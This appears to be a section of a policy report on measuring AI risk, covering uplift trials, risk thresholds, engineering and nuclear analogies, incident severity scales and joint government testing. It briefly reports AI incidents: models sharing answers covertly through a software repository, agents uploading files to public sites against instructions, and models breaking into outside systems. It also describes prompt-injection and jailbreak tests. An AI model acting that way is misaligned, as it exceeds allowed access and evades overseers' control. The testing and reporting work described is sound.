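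Outside checks have so far been uneven. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 on AI research before its release and considered it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate that research. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR approved the final text. METR did not test the model on biology, so its finding can't be used to check the biology verdict.

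### Measuring the help directly

Experimenters can avoid arguing about levels by measuring how much better people do with a model than without it, which is what the frameworks are about. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned participants to have access to AI models or only to the internet. Participants worked on a core set of tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from genetic material.

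The AI models made no significant difference. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet. Those percentages represent about nine people across both groups, so the trial could only have detected a very large effect. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points in favour of the internet-only group to 6 in favour of the AI group, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

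The trial covers models from mid-2025, not Mythos 5.2 or any other 2026 model. Because it tests novices, it is relevant to the companies' lower thresholds but has little bearing on the higher ones. The three companies had added safeguards for this generation of models as a precaution. The results don't show that the precaution was wrong, because the interval reaches 2.62, which is consistent with the models helping a good deal. The trial also shows that good scores on written biology tests are a poor substitute for watching people at a laboratory bench.

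This kind of measurement also has a unit. A ratio of 1.4 means the same in every country if the people, the task and the alternative to the model are the same. The alternative is the easiest of these to overlook. OpenAI's Tier 2 compares a model with the tools people had in 2021, while Hong and colleagues used the internet of 2025 as the alternative. Suppose that 4% of novices succeed at a task with the tools of 2021, 6% with today's search engines and 9% with an AI model. The model multiplies success by 2.25 on OpenAI's comparison and by 1.5 on the other. If the threshold were a doubling, the model would cross it only on OpenAI's comparison.

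Studies can also compare two AI models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study is a pilot on one task, but its design would suit a regulator judging a new release, because it shows how much a model adds to what is already available and does not require participants who have never used AI.

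Its main disadvantage is that it takes a long time. The participants in the biology trial finished in August 2025, Hong and colleagues published their results six months later, and by then the companies had replaced the models. A trial of a dangerous task also needs a safe substitute task, and experts may disagree about how closely it resembles the original.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU published its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. Signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act until technical standards are ready. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. For models that could cause large-scale harm, the Code requires each signatory to define its own risk tiers, mainly in terms of capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the developer's models have not yet reached.

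The Code does not prescribe what the tiers are. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the point of view of an invented developer, illustrates what this allows. A model reaches its cyber tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The biology tier has no comparable unit of measurement. It covers models that significantly raise a non-expert's chance of making a weapon that could kill more than 100 people, and METR found no better way to make this concrete than to name three existing models: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. A new model that does about as well as these on biology benchmarks counts as having reached the tier, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise.

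The kilogram worked this way when it was a metal cylinder near Paris, except that anyone could have their weights compared with it. Developers withdraw old models, and the three companies had not even shown that their models were dangerous. Hong and colleagues' trial is the kind of study meant in the draft, but its interval is too wide to confirm or overturn the presumption.

The Code is stricter about the quality of evaluations, which must have internal and external validity. A biology test would lack internal validity if the model scored badly only because a filter blocked its answers. To show external validity, a written virology test would need evidence that its scores predict success in a laboratory. Evaluations must also be reproducible, meaning that another evaluator with the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results.

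These requirements could considerably improve each company's evidence, but they don't make the companies' results comparable, because Anthropic and OpenAI could each run a valid, reproducible test of a different thing. The Code also gives regulators no common scale for comparing the two results, because each signatory defines its own tiers.

### Should shared thresholds come first?

Some of these problems would disappear if governments agreed on a threshold and made every company use it. They have good reason to do this before the science is ready. How much danger a society accepts is a political question that better measurements won't settle. Measurement is also slow, as the biology trial shows, while models change every few months. With a threshold, researchers would also know what to measure. In 2025, three competing companies took similar precautions within a few months of one another,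 using differently worded thresholds and no common test, which suggests that a threshold can work without a unit of measurement.

That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the companies acted when they could not rule out a danger. That test separates models only while evaluators can rule out the danger for some of them. Once every new model is so good at biology that evaluators cannot rule out the danger, all new models cross the threshold. The threshold still usefully triggers safeguards, but it no longer distinguishes a model that would help an attacker slightly from one that would help a great deal.

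Putting a number in the threshold doesn't solve this by itself. If the eight hours in METR's example were applied to the general horizons of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the best estimates would put the first two models below the threshold and the third above it. But all three intervals include eight hours, so a regulator could not be confident about any of them. If the rule required the whole interval to stay below eight hours, all three models would exceed the threshold, and a developer could avoid that result by paying for more tasks to narrow the interval. A shared threshold has to include a rule for uncertainty, and nobody can write a sensible one without knowing how large the uncertainty is.

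Anthropic's policy, for example, sets its threshold for AI research at the point where AI capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the policy and a METR investigation of the company that Anthropic had already crossed it. (Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the investigation.) Anthropic and Cotra disagree even though the threshold is numerical, because there is no settled way to measure the speed of AI progress.

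Outsiders can't easily resolve the disagreement either. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the matter.

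Governments can therefore adopt a shared threshold early if its purpose is to make companies careful. A wrong verdict would lead to some unnecessary safeguards or a delay, and each company can keep using its own tests. But a shared threshold is a poor basis for accepting another country's verdict, because a government that did so would also be accepting every hidden choice behind that verdict.

Before governments can share a threshold, they must define the measurand, the quantity being measured. This requires less agreement than a finished measure does. For biology, they would have to agree on who receives the model's help, what those people are trying to do, which tools they would otherwise have, and whether the model's safeguards are switched on. Governments could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the limit should be a 1.5-fold or a threefold increase in success. Each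 could then apply its own limit to the same trial.

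## Measuring harm: probability estimates and incident severity

A trial can show that an AI model makes novices 1.5 times as likely to succeed at a dangerous task, but not how many people will attempt the task or how much damage they would do. Other industries measure damage more directly in two ways. Engineers estimate how likely an accident is, and nuclear regulators grade how severe an accident was.

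### How engineers set numerical targets

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protection, such as a valve that shuts off the gas when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each limiting how often a safety function may fail.

| Level | Functions needed occasionally: chance of failing when needed | Functions in constant use: dangerous failures |
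|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours |

An engineer starts with the acceptable rate of harm and works out how reliable the safety valve must be. Suppose that dangerous pressure surges occur once in 10 years and the operator accepts one explosion in 50,000 years. The valve can then fail in at most one surge in 5,000, which requires safety integrity level (SIL) 3.

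Manufacturers support such figures with failure records from tests, returned products and databases that operators share. The records are useful because thousands of nearly identical valves wear out in similar ways. IEC 61508 uses calculated failure rates only for random hardware failures, because software doesn't wear out. A bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, so for software the standard prescribes stricter development methods at each higher level. An AI model doesn't wear out either, and no parts database lists a failure rate for it.

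In probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear engineers list the events that could start an accident and follow each one through the safeguards that would have to fail. If a plant loses grid power once in 30 years, its backup generators all fail in 1 of 1,000 such cases, and operators don't restore power in time in 1 of 10 of those, this sequence damages the reactor core once in 300,000 years. The engineers then add up the frequencies of all the sequences. The US regulator's benchmark for the total is one in 10,000 per reactor per year.

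These multiplications can greatly underestimate risk when safeguards fail together. Two backup generators that each fail to start one time in 50 would both fail one time in 2,500 if their failures were independent, but at Fukushima in 2011 a single tsunami flooded nearly all of the plant's generators. Engineers can at least compare their estimates with experience. Five power reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years.

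The first big American assessment, in 1975, understated its uncertainty, and four years later the regulator stopped treating its overall risk figure as reliable. The method stayed in use because it was good at finding a plant's weak points. Developers hope to apply some of this rigour to AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, but acknowledges that matching aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

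### What a clean test record proves

An evaluator without failure records can still run a test many times and count the failures. If there are none, statisticians use the rule of three. Suppose the true failure rate is *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

An evaluator who runs *n* tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 such tests, that limit is 3 in 10,000. A chatbot that failed that often while answering a billion prompts a day would fail 300,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests if none fail, and about 4.7 million if one does. An engineer would have to run a machine continuously for about 34,000 years without a dangerous failure to show by testing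 alone that it meets SIL 4.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If an evaluator writes 100 prompts and makes 100 variants of each, and all the variants of a prompt succeed or fail together, the 10,000 tests count as only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3%. Attackers are a bigger problem because they don't choose prompts at random, and someone who finds the one prompt in a million that works can use it every time.

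### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Analysts can also build up an estimate from parts, as nuclear engineers do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The project, led by the organisation SaferAI, estimates yearly economic damage as:

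number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

With 100 criminal groups, 20 attempts each, a 5% success rate and $200,000 per success (all invented), the damage is $20 million a year. The real model takes more work:

1. The researchers estimate a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review.
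2. They split each attack into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they multiply the probabilities, each one conditional on success in the step before.
3. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve a given benchmark task. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.
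4. A computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, which produces a spread of possible yearly damage instead of a single figure.

Small changes in the chance of success at each step can greatly change an attack's overall chance of success. An attack that requires ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds about 35% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 95%, the attack succeeds about 60% of the time.

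The human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and level of AI ability, each specialist gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The specialists then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. This method is called expert elicitation, and is unrelated to the elicitation of an AI model's abilities. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

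The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline and seems to have overlooked the baseline. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some outliers were about as sure as everyone else, though they should have given wider ranges.

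The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increases total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Such gaps are likely because the calculation multiplies four factors. If one expert thinks AI raises each factor 1.2-fold and another thinks it doubles each one, the first gets about twice the baseline damage and the second gets 16 times.

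The best AI of October 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which is right given how much the experts disagreed. The model is more useful for showing what they disagree about. For example, if they mainly disagree about the number of attackers, better police data would help but another hacking benchmark would not.

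*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that nuclear regulators also rely on expert judgement. They can combine it with decades of records on pumps, valves and generators, but nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted attacks.

### Why extinction estimates are not measurements

Some researchers ask experts directly for the probability of a catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided their probabilities among five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organisations and governments took no further precautions, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a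 catastrophe by late 2030 was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

The 95% interval around the 21.5% average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It shows roughly how much the average might change with another panel of similar experts, and the true probability could easily lie outside it. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

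Individual estimates of the risk of human extinction are even less like measurements. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which the specialists' median estimate of the risk from AI this century was roughly 3%. The median for the superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, was 0.38%, even though the two groups had spent months exchanging arguments.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% usually doesn't say exactly what the estimate covers, such as whether it includes a nuclear war that AI helped to start or assumes that governments will intervene. No procedure would lead a second person to the same number, and no chain of comparisons ties it to a reference. Researchers can check a weather forecaster's 10% against hundreds of days, but they can't check an extinction forecast that way. A good record on shorter-term questions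 is some reason to listen to a forecaster, but it is weak evidence about an event unlike any of those questions. These estimates still show what well-informed people believe, and a government may reasonably act on them.

### The nuclear incident scale

Severity is easier to judge than probability because it is judged after an incident has happened. The best-known incident severity scale is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced in 1990, four years after Chernobyl.

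| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | A member of the public receives more than the legal yearly dose |
| 2 | Incident | A worker receives more than the legal yearly dose |
| 3 | Serious incident | Davis-Besse, US, 2002 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, US, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
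| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 |

Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Assessors rate an event's effects on people and the environment, the damage to radiation barriers inside the plant, and the failure of layers of protection, known as defence in depth. The highest of the three ratings counts, so an event that harms nobody can still reach level 3. At Davis-Besse, acid ate through the steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The US regulator later estimated the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

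The country where the event happened assigns the level, and the IAEA passes it on. This makes the scale acceptable to governments but leaves room for delay and error. Japan first put Fukushima at level 4, then at 5, and a month after the accident at 7. The scale is also coarse at the top. Fukushima and Chernobyl are both level 7, although Japan estimated that Fukushima released about a tenth as much radioactivity.

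### AI has several severity scales

The OECD distinguishes AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm, from AI incidents, which have led to harm. A serious incident involves, for example, a death or a serious violation of human rights, and a disaster disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope alone. In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria. The severity categories are a reasonable start, but the steps between them have no known size, and a "serious incident" can involve one death or a thousand.

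The scale that Saeri and colleagues used has numeric thresholds, but they equate casualties with financial losses inconsistently. "Substantial" harm means 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in losses, so one casualty is roughly equivalent to $1 million. At the boundary of "catastrophic", a million deaths are equivalent to $100 billion, or $100,000 each. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, which fall between "severe" and "catastrophic". The researchers acknowledge that the types of harm at a given level may not be equivalent.

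Companies use the same words for different levels of harm. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $300 billion is "severe" under this framework but "catastrophic" on the experts' scale. An accident that kills 60 people would be "catastrophic" under OpenAI's other framework, which sets the threshold at 50 deaths, but only "substantial" on the experts' scale, two levels below catastrophic.

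### OpenAI's proposal for common severity levels

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting protocols. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the standards could cover how to classify, track and report incidents, with common severity levels. National AI safety institutes and industry bodies would develop them, coordinated by the NIST centre for AI standards, and each government would decide whether to make them law. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the standards to apply to incidents both in tests before release and in real use. The United States and China were then discussing a duty to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, which would require them to agree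 on which incidents are that serious.

OpenAI had published its own reporting rules five days earlier, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of worrying behaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the process. Any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it. The company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, often involving other companies, take longer.

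A severity scale for AI would have to rank incidents like those in the six reports. In one, models used an internal software repository as a message board to share answers between training samples that should have been separate. In another, agents that had been told to use only local files uploaded a workbook to public websites so that other agents could fetch it. Neither incident seems to have injured anyone or cost much, so a scale based on deaths and dollars would put both at the bottom. A scale with a defence-in-depth criterion could rank the public upload higher, because the data left the company. It could rank the earlier breach of Hugging Face higher still, because the models got into another company's systems and private data. OpenAI has called that breach its most severe event of this kind, but without a published scale outsiders can't tell how much more severe it was.

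Existing reporting rules don't fit some AI incidents well. California requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes a German wiki filled by AI agents. The incident was neither clearly a security breach nor clearly a serious harm under the Code. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks without disclosing it.

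### Incidents per what?

Even if every incident is graded perfectly, the data mean little without a measure of exposure, the number of opportunities for something to go wrong. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls measuring exposure the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be using them twice as much, or detection and reporting may have improved.

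Self-driving cars are the exception, because US regulators can compare crashes with miles driven. For most other uses nobody has agreed on what to count. In a hospital, the denominator could be every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responded to one, or every patient visit in which a system was active. Suppose a hospital records 12 harmful outcomes in a year:

| Denominator | Number (invented) | Harmful outcomes per 100,000 |
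|---|---|---|
| AI outputs | 600,000 | 2 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 40,000 | 30 |
| Patient visits involving AI | 8,000 | 150 |

If two hospitals provide identical care, one that reports the first rate will look 75 times as safe as one that reports the last. Santoro does not favour any one denominator and notes that even a well-measured rate would not show whether the AI caused the harm. Showing that requires a comparison with patients treated without the AI.

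The same problem affects incidents with AI agents. OpenAI's six reports and Anthropic's four cases of models breaking into outside systems don't show which company has the safer models. One company's agents may have worked ten times as many hours as the other's, or its staff may have searched the logs more thoroughly. Ranking companies by raw counts would therefore punish those that search harder. The IAEA similarly warns against using INES to compare the safety of countries, because they report minor events differently. Developers could supply part of the denominator, as Williams and colleagues did when they reported misbehaviour per 100,000 ChatGPT responses.

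### Would severity grades be easier to agree on?

Governments could probably agree on severity grades years before they agree on probabilities. Grading an incident requires shared definitions and an account of what happened, while estimating a probability also requires agreement about attackers, defences and future models, which nine specialists working on one type of attack couldn't reach. INES also shows that rival states can adopt a common scale while each keeps control of its own ratings.

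Severity grades for AI incidents would be rougher than those for nuclear incidents. INES can tie its upper levels to the amount of radioactivity released, but there is no such quantity for manipulation or lost privacy, and it is often unclear how much an AI system contributed to a crime. A first version could avoid much of this difficulty by grading deaths, financial loss and failed safeguards separately. Regulators shouldn't average the grades, because the scale is ordinal.

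The grades would also be self-serving if developers assigned them alone. OpenAI's staff decide which cases to disclose, and senior leadership hears appeals from employees who disagree. Under INES, a plant's rating normally goes through a national authority before publication, and a manual of about 200 pages limits that authority's discretion. Without similar checks for AI, two companies could apply "level 2" differently even if they used the same definitions.

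Severity grades can't replace probabilities in decisions about new models, because a regulator has to consider kinds of harm that haven't happened yet and a severity scale grades only past events. But graded incidents would gradually provide the failure records that AI risk models lack, provided the systems' hours of use are also known. If agents got past a safeguard once in 10,000 hours of work, analysts could use that rate instead of an expert's guess, at least until a new model behaved differently.

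## The same tests run by several governments, 2024 to 2026

Most of the measurements described so far were each made by a single developer, institute or research team, so it is hard to know how much a result would change if someone else measured it. Metrologists find this out with an interlaboratory comparison, in which several laboratories independently measure the same item, such as a steel part, and check whether their results agree within their stated uncertainties.

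AI's closest equivalent is three joint exercises by the Network. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

### November 2024: three institutes test one model

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether the model makes up answers. The US institute also ran general-knowledge questions in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

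| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 94.8 ± 0.6% | 96.4 ± 0.5% |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score (overlap with the correct answer) | 77.5% | 73.3 ± 0.4% | 82.7 ± 0.3% |
| SQuAD2.0 prompt | Four worked examples, basic instructions | No examples, basic instructions | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their results at first differed by more than 5 points. They shared their code and transcripts, and traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's output and to the way their programs picked out the final answer. A program marks a correct solution wrong if it cuts off the output too early or doesn't recognise the answer.

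An error bar would not have revealed this mistake. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so Singapore working alone could have reported 89.9% with a standard error of 0.8 points, and that score would have been about six points too low. The British and American ± figures match one standard error for a test of this size. If they are standard errors, the remaining 1.6-point gap between the two institutes is about two standard errors. Because both institutes used the same questions, chance explains even less of the gap than that figure implies, and a small difference in method probably remained.

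On SQuAD2.0 the institutes deliberately used different prompts, and the American institute spent extra time improving its own. The British and American scores are 9.4 points apart, or nearly 19 standard errors. Both can be correct, because the British institute tested the model with basic prompts and the American institute used carefully tuned ones.

The institutes also used two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and the UK's Inspect, which send questions to the model, collect its answers and score them. As with ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark alone did not determine the score. The Network didn't publish separate scores for each platform, so the pilot can't show how much the software affected the results.

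### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which tested whether safeguards hold in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, 400 of them from AILuminate. The institutes worked in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though some languages had only part of the set. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third model graded the responses, and people checked the grades in each language.

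On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Results were mostly a little worse in other languages than in English, and jailbreaking was the weakest area. Prompt injection is an attempt to override a model's original instructions with hidden or conflicting ones. When the Japanese institute ran the tests itself, these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% of the time in English.

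The automatic grader disagreed with people on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In Japan's breakdown of the 400 AILuminate prompts, people judged 81 of one model's responses unacceptable, and the grader flagged 41 of them. For the other model, it flagged 11 of 30. It never rejected a response that people had accepted. The grader ranked the two models in the same order as people did, but it put their failure rates at 10% and 3%, when the human figures were 20% and 7.5%. A regulator that allowed a failure rate of up to 15% would pass both models on the automatic grades but only one on the human grades.

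The human grades are not a reliable standard either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. A French and an English annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French annotator thought the answers were detailed enough to act on. One model explained how to make fake videos of a public figure and added a warning. This was acceptable under the guidelines, but Canada's Cantonese annotator found that questionable. In other cases, human graders rejected harmful advice despite a warning.

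Translation changed what some prompts tested. The Malay version of a request to "forge" handwriting used a neutral word for "copy". A request for a poem by T. S. Eliot was meant to test for copyright violations, but the Cantonese annotator was applying Canadian law, under which Eliot's copyright had expired. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu result largely reflects its English responses. Annotators also marked some Telugu responses as harmless because the responses were unrelated to the question.

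A separate strand covered cybersecurity. The UK ran Mistral Large through 800 attempts on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that Murray and colleagues later used in their risk model, and 130,000 on a benchmark developed by France. The institutes agreed on prompts in advance and all used Inspect. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling results, as they had in the pilot. But a mistake in a shared platform affects everyone's results equally, so comparing them won't reveal it.

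### July 2025: AI agents

Nine members, not including the United States, took part in the exercise on agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on cybersecurity.

To test for fraud and leaks, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay dropped. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the agent could easily leak a password by accident. Depending on the language, the larger, closed model passed 33–57% of the tasks and the smaller, open model passed 14–35%. Two other models graded the results, and their grades differed from human grades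 about 23% and 28% of the time on average.

These pass rates mix safety with competence. An agent passed a malicious task only by refusing outright, but it failed a harmless one if it refused or couldn't complete it. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Both models did better in Farsi than in English when the user was honest, even if the task contained a hidden attack. The Canadian team suspected that the models looked safer in Farsi because they were worse at following the malicious instruction, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they improved.

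With only 156 tasks, chance can also move a pass rate near 50% by about 8 points either way. Even the English baseline is uncertain, since Canada's chapter gives the larger model's English pass rate as 57.1% and France's gives it as 60%. This may be because the teams differed on whether to count tasks that nobody could assess. Dividing 89 passes by all 156 tasks gives 57.1%, and leaving out eight tasks gives 60.1%.

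In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, called E and F, on Cybench and Intercode, a set of 79 easier challenges. They began with the same settings and ten attempts per task. Each then varied a different setting, such as the prompt, the tools or the temperature (randomness). They combined the results using HiBayES, a Bayesian method related to NIST's mixed model, with 95% credible intervals.

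The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt and a temperature of 1.0, Model E solved 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. Doubling the token limit did not help much either, although Model E had reached the original limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Seah and colleagues caution that this may not hold for more capable models.

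Reading the transcripts revealed faults that the scores did not show. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every institute would have run the task with the same error, so even perfect agreement between their scores would not have shown that the scores were right.

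The published findings also contradict each other about which model did worse at high temperatures. The detailed analysis shows that Model E did worse and Model F was hardly affected. The list of key findings and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reverse the two models. The detailed analysis is probably right, because several separate results support it. Outsiders can't confirm this by repeating the test, because the models are anonymous.

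### What a formal comparison would add

A formal interlaboratory comparison has four elements that the exercises had only in part.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Languages, 2025 | Agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference value for the model's score | No | No | No |
| Independent replication | Yes, by three institutes | Australia and Japan each reran one language | Very little, since institutes mostly varied different settings |
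| Stated uncertainty | UK and US only | No, apart from a few consistency checks | Only for cybersecurity |
| Criterion for agreement | No | No | No |

A benchmark's answer key shows whether each answer is right, but not what score a correctly run test of the model should produce. Without that score, institutes can tell that their results differ but not whose are wrong. They also need to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, given their stated uncertainties. In the language exercise, repeated runs in English and Japanese were "deemed to be sufficiently consistent", which leaves the acceptable difference to the organisers' judgement.

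The institutes have worked less independently of one another since the pilot. The pilot was the smallest exercise, but it came closest to a real comparison because three teams produced their own answers. Even so, Singapore corrected its result after seeing the others' work. That was sensible for a joint study of methods, but in a formal test of a laboratory's competence the original 89.9% would have counted. In the later exercises, the institutes divided the work, so they covered more languages and settings but learned less about whether two institutes would get the same result.

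It is also unclear how many members could repeat a test on their own. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's documented role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya went from checking Kiswahili responses to writing ten new fraud tasks, but the published documents don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. They may have chosen this division of labour, but a government asked to rely on an institute's results would want to see that the institute can produce them.

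The arrangement also affects quality. In the agent exercise, automatic grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the grading tools.

### From safety institutes to measurement science

In December 2025 the Network took its present name, which no longer contains the word "safety". Its members met in San Diego that month, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported the outcome in February 2026. The UK is coordinating the Network in 2026.

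The members agreed on eight points:

- Evaluators should define an evaluation's purpose before starting.
- Methods should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable.
- Test settings should suit the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its typical performance.
- Evaluators should check quality throughout, for example by reading transcripts.
- Reports should describe each evaluation separately.
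- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Evaluators should strengthen validity and include estimates of uncertainty.
- Evaluations should consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these points address problems in the joint exercises. They are also easy for governments to accept, because none commits them to acting on a result.

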